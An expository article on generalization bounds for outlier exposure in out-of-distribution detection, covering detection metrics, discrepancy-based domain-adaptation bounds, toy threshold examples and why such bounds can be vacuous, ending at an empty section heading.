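# Generalization bounds for outlier exposure when surrogate and test outliers differ

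## Outlier exposure and its two outlier distributions

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs from outside a machine learning model's training distribution. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will still pick one of the ten when given a picture of a mountain. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) gives the example of a news summarization model that receives a cooking recipe. In both cases the system would do better to flag the input than to answer. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID) data, and the others are called OOD inputs, or outliers.

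Outlier exposure (OE), which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed in 2018, is a widely used way to train an outlier detector. The developer trains a classifier on ordinary data and a large collection of surrogate outliers, with a penalty that discourages confident predictions on the outliers. The surrogate outliers come from a distribution A that the developer picks. The test outliers, which the detector encounters after training, come from a distribution T that nobody knows in advance. How large a share of the outliers from T can a detector trained with outliers from A miss?

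Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that even if ID data and outliers never overlap, no algorithm that is given only ID samples can find a near-perfect detector for every such pair of distributions. Surrogate outliers add information about A, which may differ from the test outlier distribution.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

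Most detectors compute a score S(x) that is high for inputs that look familiar, then compare it with a threshold τ. They accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and flag it as an outlier otherwise. The simplest common score, from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Outliers tend to get lower values than ID inputs, but their values can still be high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted class a probability of 91%.

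A detector can make two kinds of error: flagging an ID input (a false alarm) or accepting an outlier (a miss). Raising τ reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate. The permitted false alarm rate, α, is usually set at 5%. *In or Out?* (2023) defines the resulting measure, FPR95, as the fraction of outliers the detector accepts when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is the miss rate at α = 0.05, and lower is better.

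The other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores higher than a randomly drawn outlier, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

FPR stands for "false positive rate". FPR95 treats ID inputs as the positives, so it measures how often the detector mistakes outliers for ID inputs. This reverses the usual convention in anomaly detection, where the anomaly is the positive case and a false positive is a normal input flagged as an anomaly.

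| Error | Plain name | Name if ID inputs are "positive" | Name if outliers are "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags an ID input | False alarm | False negative | False positive |
| The detector accepts an outlier | Miss | False positive | False negative |

OOD papers disagree about which class counts as positive. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts ID inputs as positive, while its next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts outliers as positive. Read literally, the false positive rate at 95% true positives would then be the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, which is a different number from the rate under the first convention. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, combines the two conventions by counting outliers as positive but measuring at the point where the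 detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of outliers taken for ID and then links it to "false alarms". *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) explains a low FPR95 as few ID samples wrongly flagged. AUROC does not depend on this choice because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" also avoid the problem.

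### The training objective

Let the classifier have K classes and let fₖ(x) be the probability it gives to class k. Outlier exposure chooses the classifier's parameters to minimize

E over ID pairs (x, y) of [ −log f_y(x) ] + λ · E over x from A of [ −(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x) ].

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the classifier gives the correct label y a higher probability. The second part is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the K classes and the prediction. It reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for a uniform prediction and 4.15 for a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to accuracy on ID data. Tamang and colleagues, for instance, set λ to 0.5 and fine-tune an already trained classifier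 for up to ten passes over the data.

Some papers write the second part as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which subtracts the constant log K and does not affect training. OE keeps the original set of classes, unlike the alternative of adding an explicit "outlier" class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two approaches on plant disease classification.

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that the uniform target erases useful similarities between outliers and classes. For example, a school bus used as an outlier should stay closer to "truck" than to "cat". Their softened targets lower FPR95 relative to plain OE by between 0.64% and 9.11% across six comparisons. These targets change what the classifier learns from each surrogate outlier, but whether what it learns applies to outliers from T remains an open question.

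A low loss limits the miss rate, even though the objective does not include the miss rate. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.5 on the maximum softmax probability, any outlier that the detector misses has a class with probability at least 0.5, so its loss exceeds the minimum, log 10, by at least 0.368. If the average excess over the surrogate outliers is 0.037, then at most about a tenth of them can be misses, because a larger share would by itself push the average higher. This reasoning applies to whichever distribution the loss is averaged over, which in training is A.

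### Where the two sets of outliers come from

Early work on images took its surrogate outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Tamang and colleagues note that researchers have stopped using this dataset because it contains offensive and prejudicial pictures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images as a replacement in *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their method. They removed, among others, pictures belonging to the classes of CIFAR, a pair of small-photograph datasets that are often used as ID data.

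OpenOOD v1.5 uses a more controlled set, TIN-597, for the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 classes of the large photo collection ImageNet-1K that do not appear in its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet, and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR. For text, a common surrogate is C4, a large and diverse corpus.

The test outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier fall into two groups. The "near" group, which resembles the ID data, consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The "far" group consists of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (digits from street photographs), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). OpenOOD v1.5 requires that surrogate and test outliers share no classes. Its predecessor allowed some overlap, which Zhang and colleagues say silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. A and T therefore differ by design in a sound benchmark. They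 also differ in practice, and Hofmann and colleagues observe that it is hard to find training outliers fully indicative of those met in use.

How much OE helps depends on the test set. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results with CIFAR-100 as ID data, OE raised AUROC over the softmax baseline from 80.27% to 88.30% on near outliers, but only from 77.76% to 81.41% on far ones. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as ID data, it raised AUROC by 1.5 points on near outliers and lowered it by 1.1 on far ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly reports that exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to TIN-597 improved detection on most test sets with unfamiliar classes, but not on MNIST, probably because digits look so unlike natural photographs. Far outliers are supposed to be easy to tell from ID data, but that evidently doesn't make them similar to the surrogates.

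### Splitting the detection risk

Suppose a fraction π of the inputs in use are outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri split the overall error rate, or risk, of a detector h accordingly:

R(h) = (1 − π) · (false alarm rate of h) + π · (miss rate of h under T).

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a relative of this formula, in which the ID part measures the classifier's loss on labelled ID data and the outlier part carries a weight of the developer's choosing. (Both papers call the weight α. It has nothing to do with the false alarm limit.)

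In the ID part of the split, training and test data come from the same distribution, so standard learning theory applies, and anyone with a fresh sample of ID inputs can measure the false alarm rate. This assumes that the ID distribution stays the same after deployment. Blurred photographs of familiar dogs would break the assumption, and Zhang and colleagues test that situation separately. Only the outlier part needs an argument that carries a result from one distribution to another, because training gives evidence about the miss rate under A, while the formula contains the miss rate under T.

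It also helps to consider false alarms and misses separately when reading a guarantee, because a bound on the overall error R(h) could be low even if the detector misses every outlier. For example, if 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% makes 495 false alarms and 20 misses, an overall error of 5.15%. If the outliers change so that the detector misses all of them, the overall error rises only to 5.95%.

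### What a generalization bound contains

A generalization bound is a theorem of the form: with high probability over the draw of the training sample, the error on new data is at most such-and-such. For outlier exposure one can see its parts by adding and subtracting the same quantities:

miss rate under T = (miss rate on the m surrogate samples)
 + [miss rate under A − miss rate on the m samples]
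 + [miss rate under T − miss rate under A].

The first line is the empirical error, which the developer can measure. The first bracket is sampling error. For a single detector fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that this bracket is below √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.039 for m = 1,000 surrogate outliers and 0.0039 for m = 100,000.

Training, however, picks the detector after looking at the sample, and a rich enough hypothesis class (the set of detectors that training can choose from) will contain some that fit the sample by luck. The bound therefore needs a complexity term that covers the whole class at once. This term can be based on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that detectors in the class can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way. For detectors of the form "flag if x is above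 t", the VC dimension is 1. The term can also be based on Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best-fitting detector in the class matches random labels on a sample, on average. For a fixed class of finite VC dimension, the complexity term shrinks roughly like 1/√m.

The last bracket is the shift term, which does not contain m. A million more surrogate outliers would give a very precise estimate of the miss rate under A but would not change the gap between A and T. In the bound of Wang and colleagues, which has this form, the trained model's risk is at most the lowest achievable sum of ID risk and weighted surrogate risk, plus terms of order 1/√n and 1/√m for n ID samples and m surrogate samples, plus a term proportional to a distance between A and T. Other theorists use a discrepancy between the two distributions as the last term, or assume that A covers the regions where T falls.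 Since a miss rate never exceeds 1, a shift term of 1 or more makes the bound vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible miss rate.

A simple hypothesis class does not remove the shift term. Garov and Chaudhuri adapt the VC dimension to families of ID and outlier distributions, and give a family of dimension 1, nearly the simplest possible, in which ID samples alone are not enough for learning.

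### A one-dimensional example

A toy example lets us compare the different ways of defining the shift term. Inputs are single numbers, with ID data uniform on [0, 1] and surrogate outliers uniform on [2, 3]. The trained detector flags x if it is above 1.5, so it raises no false alarms and misses no surrogate outliers. We consider four choices of the distribution T.

| Test outliers | Uniform on | Position | Miss rate |
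|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | [2, 2.5] | Inside the surrogate range | 0 |
| T2 | [2.5, 3.5] | Half inside it | 0 |
| T3 | [3, 4] | Just beyond it | 0 |
| T4 | [−2, −1] | On the other side of the ID data | 1 |

The standard metrics are consistent with the table. With −x as the score, accepting 95% of ID inputs means accepting every input with x ≤ 0.95. FPR95 is 0% and AUROC is 100% for T1, T2 and T3. For T4, FPR95 is 100% and AUROC is 0%, far worse than guessing, because the detector scores every T4 outlier as more in-distribution than any ID input.

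The developer could not have predicted this from the training data. The detector "flag if x is above 1.5 or below −0.5" also makes no errors on ID data or surrogate outliers, and it catches all of T4. The two detectors agree on every point in [0, 1] and [2, 3], so drawing more samples from these intervals cannot distinguish them.

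## Bounding missed outliers by a discrepancy between distributions

Domain adaptation theory covers classifiers that are trained on one distribution, the source, and applied to another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email and then used for a new user. Outlier exposure has the same structure, with surrogate outliers as the source and test outliers as the target. Theorists have extended the main theorem of domain adaptation to outlier detection.

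### The domain-adaptation bound

Let P be the source distribution, Q the target distribution, and H a hypothesis class of classifiers that output 0 or 1. Write err_P(h) for the share of source inputs that h labels wrongly, and P(h ≠ h′) for the share of source inputs on which h and h′ disagree. Then for every h in H,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc(P, Q) + λ.

The middle term is the discrepancy, which compares how often two classifiers disagree under each distribution and takes the largest difference:

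disc(P, Q) = sup over h, h′ in H of | Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′) |.

Ben-David and colleagues define the HΔH-divergence, which is twice the discrepancy, and put half of it in the bound. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum err_P(h\*) + err_Q(h\*) that any single classifier h\* in the class achieves. With a source error of 3%, a discrepancy of 10% and a joint error of 2%, the target error is at most 15%.

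The proof takes three steps, two of which use the triangle inequality for classification errors.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h\* is wrong there too or h disagrees with h\*. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h\*) + Q(h ≠ h\*).
2. By the definition of the discrepancy, Q(h ≠ h\*) ≤ P(h ≠ h\*) + disc(P, Q).
3. If h and h\* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h\*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h\*).

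Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h\* sum to λ.

Labelled source data are enough to estimate err_P(h). For a class of finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples from both distributions are enough to estimate the discrepancy, but a developer who uses outlier exposure has no sample from T. Estimating λ would require labelled target data, so work on domain adaptation usually assumes that λ is small. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out in its account of the theorem that making the two sets of inputs look alike cannot help in that case.

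*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave an earlier form of the theorem, which compared how often each classifier outputs 1 under the two distributions instead of how often two classifiers disagree. This comparison is not enough to bound the target error in general. Suppose there are four inputs, a, b, c and d, with the source uniform on b and d and the target uniform on a and c. One classifier outputs 1 only on a and b, and the other only on b and c. Each outputs 1 half of the time under both distributions, so the 2006 distance is zero. Yet they agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. If the second classifier is always right, then λ is 0, and the first classifier has a source error of 0 but a target error of 1. The 2009 version fixes this problem because its discrepancy is 1 in this case.

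The 2006 paper also reports an experiment where the terms of the bound can be compared with an actual target error. The task was part-of-speech tagging, with financial news as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. Using all 3 million original features, a linear classifier could easily tell the two kinds of text apart, and the estimated distance was 1.796 out of a possible 2. This made the bound vacuous, but the tagger's target error was only 25.3%. Random projections of the features cut the distance to 0.223 but lost so much information that the target error rose to 56.1%. A third representation, which used unlabelled text to match words with similar roles in the two fields, had a low training loss, a distance of 0.211 and the lowest target error, 21.6%. So a small distance is useful only together with a small source error, and a large distance does not imply a large target error.

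### Total variation and disparity discrepancy

Total variation, a cruder way to compare two distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. If the correct labels follow the same rule under both distributions, the inputs on which h is wrong form one such set, so the target error exceeds the source error by at most the total variation. This bound has no λ term. Ben-David and colleagues object that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it counts differences on sets where no classifier in H would make its errors. The discrepancy leaves out such sets, so it is never larger than the total variation.

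Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the name "discrepancy distance" and extended the idea from plain errors to other losses, such as squared error. For plain errors, it is the same as the discrepancy above. They also proved a different bound, which is the sum of the best target classifier's error on the target, the discrepancy, and the best source classifier's disagreements on the source with h and with the best target classifier. This bound can be much tighter than that of Ben-David and colleagues. If the class contains only one classifier, with an error of 20% on both distributions, the new bound is 20% plus the discrepancy, while the earlier one is 60% plus the discrepancy.

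Mansour and colleagues also explain why the discrepancy involves pairs of classifiers. The quantity of interest is the probability that h differs from the correct labelling. The learner does not know the correct labelling on the target, so the theory uses every other classifier in H in its place.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, tightened the term by fixing one member of the pair. Their disparity discrepancy takes the trained classifier h as given and searches only over h′:

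d_h(P, Q) = sup over h′ in H of [ Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′) ].

It can replace disc(P, Q) in the proof above, because step 2 uses only the pair h and h\*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues wanted to minimize the term during training, which is easier when the search is over one classifier instead of two.

Their definition has no absolute value, which makes no difference if H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, as they assume. Replacing h′ by its opposite turns every disagreement with h into an agreement, which reverses the sign of the difference, so the one-sided and absolute versions are equal. Threshold detectors do not satisfy this assumption, and for them the sign matters a great deal. For example, the opposite of "accept x if it is at most 1.5" accepts only numbers above 1.5 and flags all the ID data in the toy example.

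### The transfer to outlier detection

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, applied this theory to open-set classification, which is closely related to OOD detection. An open-set classifier sorts inputs from known classes into those classes and puts everything else into one extra class, "unknown". Fang and colleagues assume that no real outliers are available for training, so they construct an artificial distribution with the same ID data and synthetic outliers. Their first theorem also applies if the outliers come from a surrogate collection A.

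Let R_T(h) be the risk of h when a fraction π of the weight falls on outliers from T, and let R_A(h) be the same risk with outliers from A. The theorem is

| R_T(h) − R_A(h) | ≤ π · [ d_h(A, T) + Λ ].

Here d_h is the disparity discrepancy between the two outlier distributions. Fang and colleagues write this discrepancy with an absolute value. Λ, the combined risk on outliers, is the smallest sum of the outlier risks under T and A that any single detector in the class achieves.

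In the proof, the ID parts of the two risks cancel because both risks contain the same ID data with the same weight. This leaves π times the difference between the two outlier risks. The proof then applies the triangle inequality with a comparison detector h′, as Ben-David and colleagues do. This restricts the theorem to losses that satisfy the triangle inequality, which includes the 0–1 loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) but not the cross-entropy that outlier exposure minimizes. Fang and colleagues also assume that A gives some probability to every region where T does. They need this assumption for their next theorem but don't use it in this proof, so the bound also holds for surrogates that miss part of T.

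This bound, like any bound on overall risk, can look stronger than it is when outliers are rare. Dividing both sides by π limits the difference in miss rates to d_h(A, T) + Λ, which is uninformative once the sum reaches 1.

Λ is easier to keep small than λ because it excludes errors on ID data. A detector that flags everything makes no errors on outliers, so Λ is zero for any class that contains it. A joint error for the whole task would also count that detector's errors on ID inputs, all of which it flags. The toy example with the test outliers T4, which lie on [−2, −1], shows the difference when ID data and outliers have equal weight. The best detector of the form "accept x if it is at most t" accepts the ID data, flags the surrogates and misses all of T4. Its joint error over the whole task is 0.5, which suggests that the class has no good detector for this problem. Λ is still 0, because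 a threshold below −2 flags every outlier. The difficulty appears instead in the discrepancy, which is 1.

### What the common label simplifies

Outlier detection has a feature that general domain adaptation lacks: we know the correct label of every outlier. It is "outlier". Let G be the acceptance region of a detector, the set of inputs it accepts as ID. The detector makes an error on an outlier exactly when the outlier falls in G, so

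miss rate under T − miss rate under A = T(G) − A(G),

where T(G) and A(G) are the probabilities of G under the two distributions. This is an equality, and it contains no joint error. The proof of Fang and colleagues passes through it, in a form that allows other losses, before the triangle inequality replaces the known label with an unknown comparison detector. In domain adaptation the theorist has no choice about that step. Here it only loosens the result.

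We do not know T(G), but we can bound the difference by its largest value over the class:

miss rate under T ≤ miss rate under A + sup over detectors in H of [ T(G′) − A(G′) ],

where G′ is the acceptance region of the detector that the supremum considers. This last term can be called the signed discrepancy. It differs from disc(A, T) in two ways. It compares the acceptance regions of single detectors instead of the regions where two detectors disagree, and it only counts cases in which the miss rate is higher under T. A detector that does better on test outliers than on surrogates is no threat, but the absolute value in disc(A, T) treats it as one.

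If H contains the detector that flags everything, the trained detector's one-sided disparity discrepancy d_h(A, T) is at least the exact difference T(G) − A(G), because the trained detector disagrees with "flag everything" exactly on its own acceptance region. It can be larger than this difference, because the supremum also covers other comparison detectors. The signed discrepancy can be larger than d_h, because it takes the worst case over every detector in H, while d_h holds the trained one fixed. Suppose the test outliers are T4 and the trained detector accepts everything up to 4. It misses all outliers from both distributions, and among threshold detectors its d_h is 0, but the signed discrepancy is 1.

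The joint error also drops out for other losses, such as the penalty in the outlier exposure objective. The difference between T and A is then the average penalty under T minus the average penalty under A, which involves no comparison detector. Wang and colleagues bound a difference of this kind with a Wasserstein distance.

### Four discrepancies in the toy example

In the toy example, the ID data are uniform on [0, 1], the surrogate outliers are uniform on [2, 3], and the trained detector accepts x if x ≤ 1.5. Let H be the class of all detectors that accept x if x ≤ t, where t is a fixed threshold for each detector. The table compares four versions of the shift term with the trained detector's actual miss rate. This miss rate equals the actual gap because the detector's surrogate miss rate is 0.

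| Test outliers | Total variation | Absolute discrepancy | Signed discrepancy | Signed, restricted | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, uniform on [2, 2.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| T2, uniform on [2.5, 3.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T3, uniform on [3, 4] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T4, uniform on [−2, −1] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Total variation here is 1 minus the overlap of the two densities. T1 and T2 each overlap A by 0.5, and T3 and T4 do not overlap it.

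The absolute discrepancy is the largest value of |T(G) − A(G)| over all thresholds t. Considering only thresholds does not improve on total variation in these four cases. For T3 the largest difference is at t = 3, where the detector accepts every surrogate outlier and no test outlier. For T4 it occurs at t = 1.5, for example, where the detector accepts every test outlier and no surrogate. The first detector is better on T than on A and the second is much worse, but the absolute value is 1 for both. Using pairs of detectors gives the same four numbers, as does the theorem of Fang and colleagues with its absolute value. The bounds are therefore vacuous both for a distribution the trained detector handles perfectly and for one it misses completely.

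Keeping the sign corrects the discrepancy for T2 and T3. Both lie further to the right than A, so every threshold accepts at least as large a share of A as of either one. T1 still has a signed discrepancy of 0.5, from the detector with t = 2.5. That detector accepts all of T1 and half of A, so training with surrogate outliers would never select it.

The last improvement is to leave such detectors out by restricting the supremum to thresholds that accept all ID data and miss no surrogate outliers, which means t between 1 and 2. These thresholds all reject the whole of T1, T2 and T3 and accept the whole of T4, so the restricted signed discrepancy is 0 for the first three and 1 for T4. The restriction is legitimate because we can check on training data, up to sampling error, that the chosen detector meets both conditions. The discrepancies change little if we allow small errors. With false alarm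 and surrogate miss rates of up to 5%, t can lie between 0.95 and 2.05. The values for T2, T3 and T4 stay the same, and the value for T1 rises to 0.05. The bound on the miss rate under T1 is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which the detector with t = 2.05 reaches.

The restricted discrepancy is more precise, but it is hard to estimate. When every detector in the restricted set has a surrogate miss rate of zero, the discrepancy is the highest test miss rate among detectors that pass training. This is very close to the quantity we wanted to bound, and calculating it requires T. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) makes a similar objection to local discrepancies in general, which it says cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation. According to *ODD* (2025), even the ordinary divergence is usually hard to estimate.

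The value also depends on the hypothesis class. Suppose we allow detectors that accept any interval [s, t]. The class then contains the two-sided detector from the original example, which accepts only [−0.5, 1.5] and catches all of T4. But it also contains one that accepts [−2, 1.5] and misses all of T4. Both pass training, so the restricted signed discrepancy for T4 is still 1. A richer class makes good detectors available, but a bound that holds for the whole class must also cover the bad ones.

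If detectors may accept any region, one that accepts [0, 1] and everything above 3 would make no training errors but would also miss half of T2 and all of T3. The restricted signed discrepancy for the four distributions would then be 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, the share of each that lies outside the surrogate range. The zeros for T2 and T3 in the table therefore depend on the assumption that any detector flagging [2, 3] also flags everything to its right. A neural network can form far more complicated regions than a threshold, so this assumption needs its own justification for networks.

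*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives an image version of the same problem. If a single pixel flips between training and test, the discrepancy can reach its maximum and make the bound vacuous, although generalization is intuitively easy. The paper instead requires the training and test distributions to roughly overlap only on the features that the learned classifier and the correct labelling depend on. In the toy example with thresholds, the relevant feature of an outlier is whether it lies to the right of the ID data, and A, T1, T2 and T3 are identical on this feature.

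### Discrepancy terms in recent work

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a bound of this type for detectors that learn from a few images per class. They start from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and use cuttings from the ID images as surrogate outliers. Their upper bound on the test error of a model f, which covers both ID classification and outlier detection, is the sum of four parts:

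- a term that grows with the training loss of f;
- the average distance between the predictions of f and those of a general model g, for which they use CLIP without further training;
- the distance between g and an ideal model f\* on test data, minus the same distance on training data;
- a remainder, which contains the sampling error and a joint error.

The third part is a discrepancy, but a much smaller one than those above. It is a signed difference for a single pair of models rather than an absolute difference for the worst pair, so it can be close to zero, or even negative, where disc(A, T) would be 1. Nobody can compute it without the ideal model and the test distribution. Li and colleagues treat it as a constant determined by the choice of g, and their training method reduces the first two parts. It is constant only in the sense that training f does not change it. The term may be large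 if g itself handles the test outliers badly, and the joint error in the remainder also depends on the test outliers.

Their experiments modestly support the method. With ImageNet-1K as ID data and one training image per class, keeping f close to CLIP lowered the average FPR95 over four test sets from 34.57% to 31.22%, compared with the same kind of training without this constraint. Almost all of the gain came from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, where FPR95 fell from 28.23% to 15.89%. FPR95 changed by less than two points on each of the other three sets, and rose on two of them. With 16 images per class, the average fell only from 29.39% to 28.83%, and AUROC got slightly worse. These comparisons show what happens when training changes the second part of the bound, but they are not evidence that the discrepancy is small.

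A small discrepancy can also work against the developer. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares test outliers with ID images corrupted by noise or other means, and proves a lower bound on the classifier's loss on the corrupted images. The bound rises as the outlier penalty falls, and it is strongest when the discrepancy between outliers and corrupted images is small. In that case, a model that gives nearly uniform predictions on outliers must also give uncertain predictions on corrupted ID images. In the paper's experiments, some leading detection methods lost about 15% in accuracy under even slight noise. So the developer wants the discrepancy, as measured by the detectors in H, to be small between surrogate and test outliers but large between outliers and corrupted ID images.

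*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) avoids adding a discrepancy and relates errors on the two outlier distributions through a transfer exponent instead.

In the appendix of *AOE*, under the heading "Generalization Bound", Wan and colleagues bound the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softened targets they assign to outliers and the "true" relations between those outliers and the ID classes. The bound depends on the number of classes, the entropy of the true relations, the model's outputs, and how strongly the method softens those outputs. It does not involve a second outlier distribution, so it has no shift term and does not limit the test miss rate. The proof also replaces the true relations with the model's own predictions plus a little random noise. The result helps explain why moderate softening might be better than a uniform target, but it concerns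 only the labels of the training outliers.

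## When the bound says nothing

A correct bound on the test miss rate can still be useless to the developer. It may be 1 or more, which rules out no miss rate. It may contain a quantity that nobody can measure, or take the same value whether the detector catches the test outliers or misses them.

### Too large, unmeasurable or insensitive

Bounds above 1 are common for neural networks, even when the shift is mild. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) computed four domain adaptation bounds for classifiers that sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The source and target data both contained plain digits and digits blended with photographs, in different proportions, so the source covered everything in the target. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, all four bounds were above 1.

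Much of the excess was sampling error. The bounds were PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a random network drawn from a distribution around the trained weights and include a penalty for the distance between this distribution and a "prior" one. Training moves the weights far from any prior chosen without the data, so the penalty is large. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore trained briefly on part of the data to choose the prior and computed the bounds on the rest. Some of the bounds then fell below 1. The tightest one includes a term that requires target labels. Another bound was nearly as tight and requires no target labels, but it requires the ratio of target density to source density, which they treated as known exactly. A developer who uses outlier exposure does not know this ratio for A and T.

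In their survey, 22 of 25 published bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, most often some version of the joint error λ. None of the 25 papers computed the value of its whole bound. More recently, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed the error of the best classifier on the training distribution from the standard guarantee. The joint error remains, and Stavropoulos notes that it is unavoidable in the worst case. Bounds for outlier exposure can do without λ, but they contain another unmeasurable quantity, the distance between A and T.

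In the toy example, the absolute discrepancy is 1 both for T3, which the detector catches, and for T4, which it misses, so it does not distinguish the two cases. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a linear classifier of circles and squares. If a line separates all source points from all target points, the usual divergences reach their maximum of 1, whatever the target points' true labels are.

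Discrepancies below 1 can have this defect too. Suppose half the test outliers are uniform on [2.5, 3] and half are uniform on [−1, −0.5]. The trained detector flags x above 1.5, so it misses the second half. The absolute discrepancy over threshold detectors is 0.5, the same as for T2, where the detector misses no outliers.

### Two detectors that fit the training data equally well

One limit remains under every choice of distance, although a better distance could fix insensitivity and better sampling theory could shrink a bound. Let B be a region that has positive probability under the test outliers, T(B) > 0, but zero probability under both the ID data and the surrogate outliers. Let h₁ be a detector that flags all of B, and let h₀ be a detector that accepts all of B and agrees with h₁ everywhere else.

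1. With probability 1, no training input falls in B. The two detectors therefore give the same output on every training input, and have the same false alarm rate and surrogate miss rate.
2. Every test outlier in B is a miss for h₀, so the test miss rate of h₀ is at least T(B).
3. Suppose a theorem states that every detector in the class H that fits the training data has a test miss rate of at most U. If H contains both detectors and h₁ fits the data, then so does h₀, and U must be at least T(B).

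This argument does not depend on sample size, so more data cannot weaken it. If all test outliers fall in B, then U is 1. Kalan and Kpotufe (2023) make the same point in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* about two detectors that are both optimal for the surrogate outliers but differ where only test outliers fall. They respond by restricting the class to detectors that flag every region without ID data.

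A good fit to the training data is no evidence that the detector h₁ is excellent, because h₀ fits equally well. But h₁ may well be excellent, and it does catch everything in B.

In practice B does not have to be empty of ID inputs. If one in 100,000 ID inputs falls in B on average, a sample of 50,000 ID inputs has a 61% chance of containing no point from B. When that happens, the two detectors give the same results on the ID sample, although their false alarm rates differ by 0.001 percentage points. B could still contain most of the test outliers.

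### How much depends on the hypothesis class

The table gives the lowest and highest test miss rates in the toy example for each of three hypothesis classes. It includes only detectors that accept all ID data, which lie in [0, 1], and flag all surrogate outliers, which lie in [2, 3].

| Detectors accept | T1, on [2, 2.5] | T2, on [2.5, 3.5] | T3, on [3, 4] | T4, on [−2, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
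| Everything up to a threshold | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| One interval | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| A union of two intervals | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A threshold detector that fits the training data also flags everything to the right of the surrogates. A detector that accepts a single interval containing [0, 1] cannot accept any of T3 without also accepting the surrogate outliers. A detector that accepts two intervals can accept [0, 1] and [3, 4] and flag the gap between them, in which case it makes no training errors but misses all of T3.

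These classes have VC dimensions of 1, 2 and 4, so with 100,000 samples the sampling error would be small for each. Performance on the new region depends instead on whether the class lets a detector treat that region differently from the surrogate outliers. Even a class of infinite VC dimension would be harmless for T3 if its detectors could take any shape below 2 but had to flag everything above 2.

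A restricted class can also guarantee failure, as thresholds do for T4. The restriction makes the result predictable, but the result is good only if the restriction suits the test outliers.

### Neural networks and the bias of training

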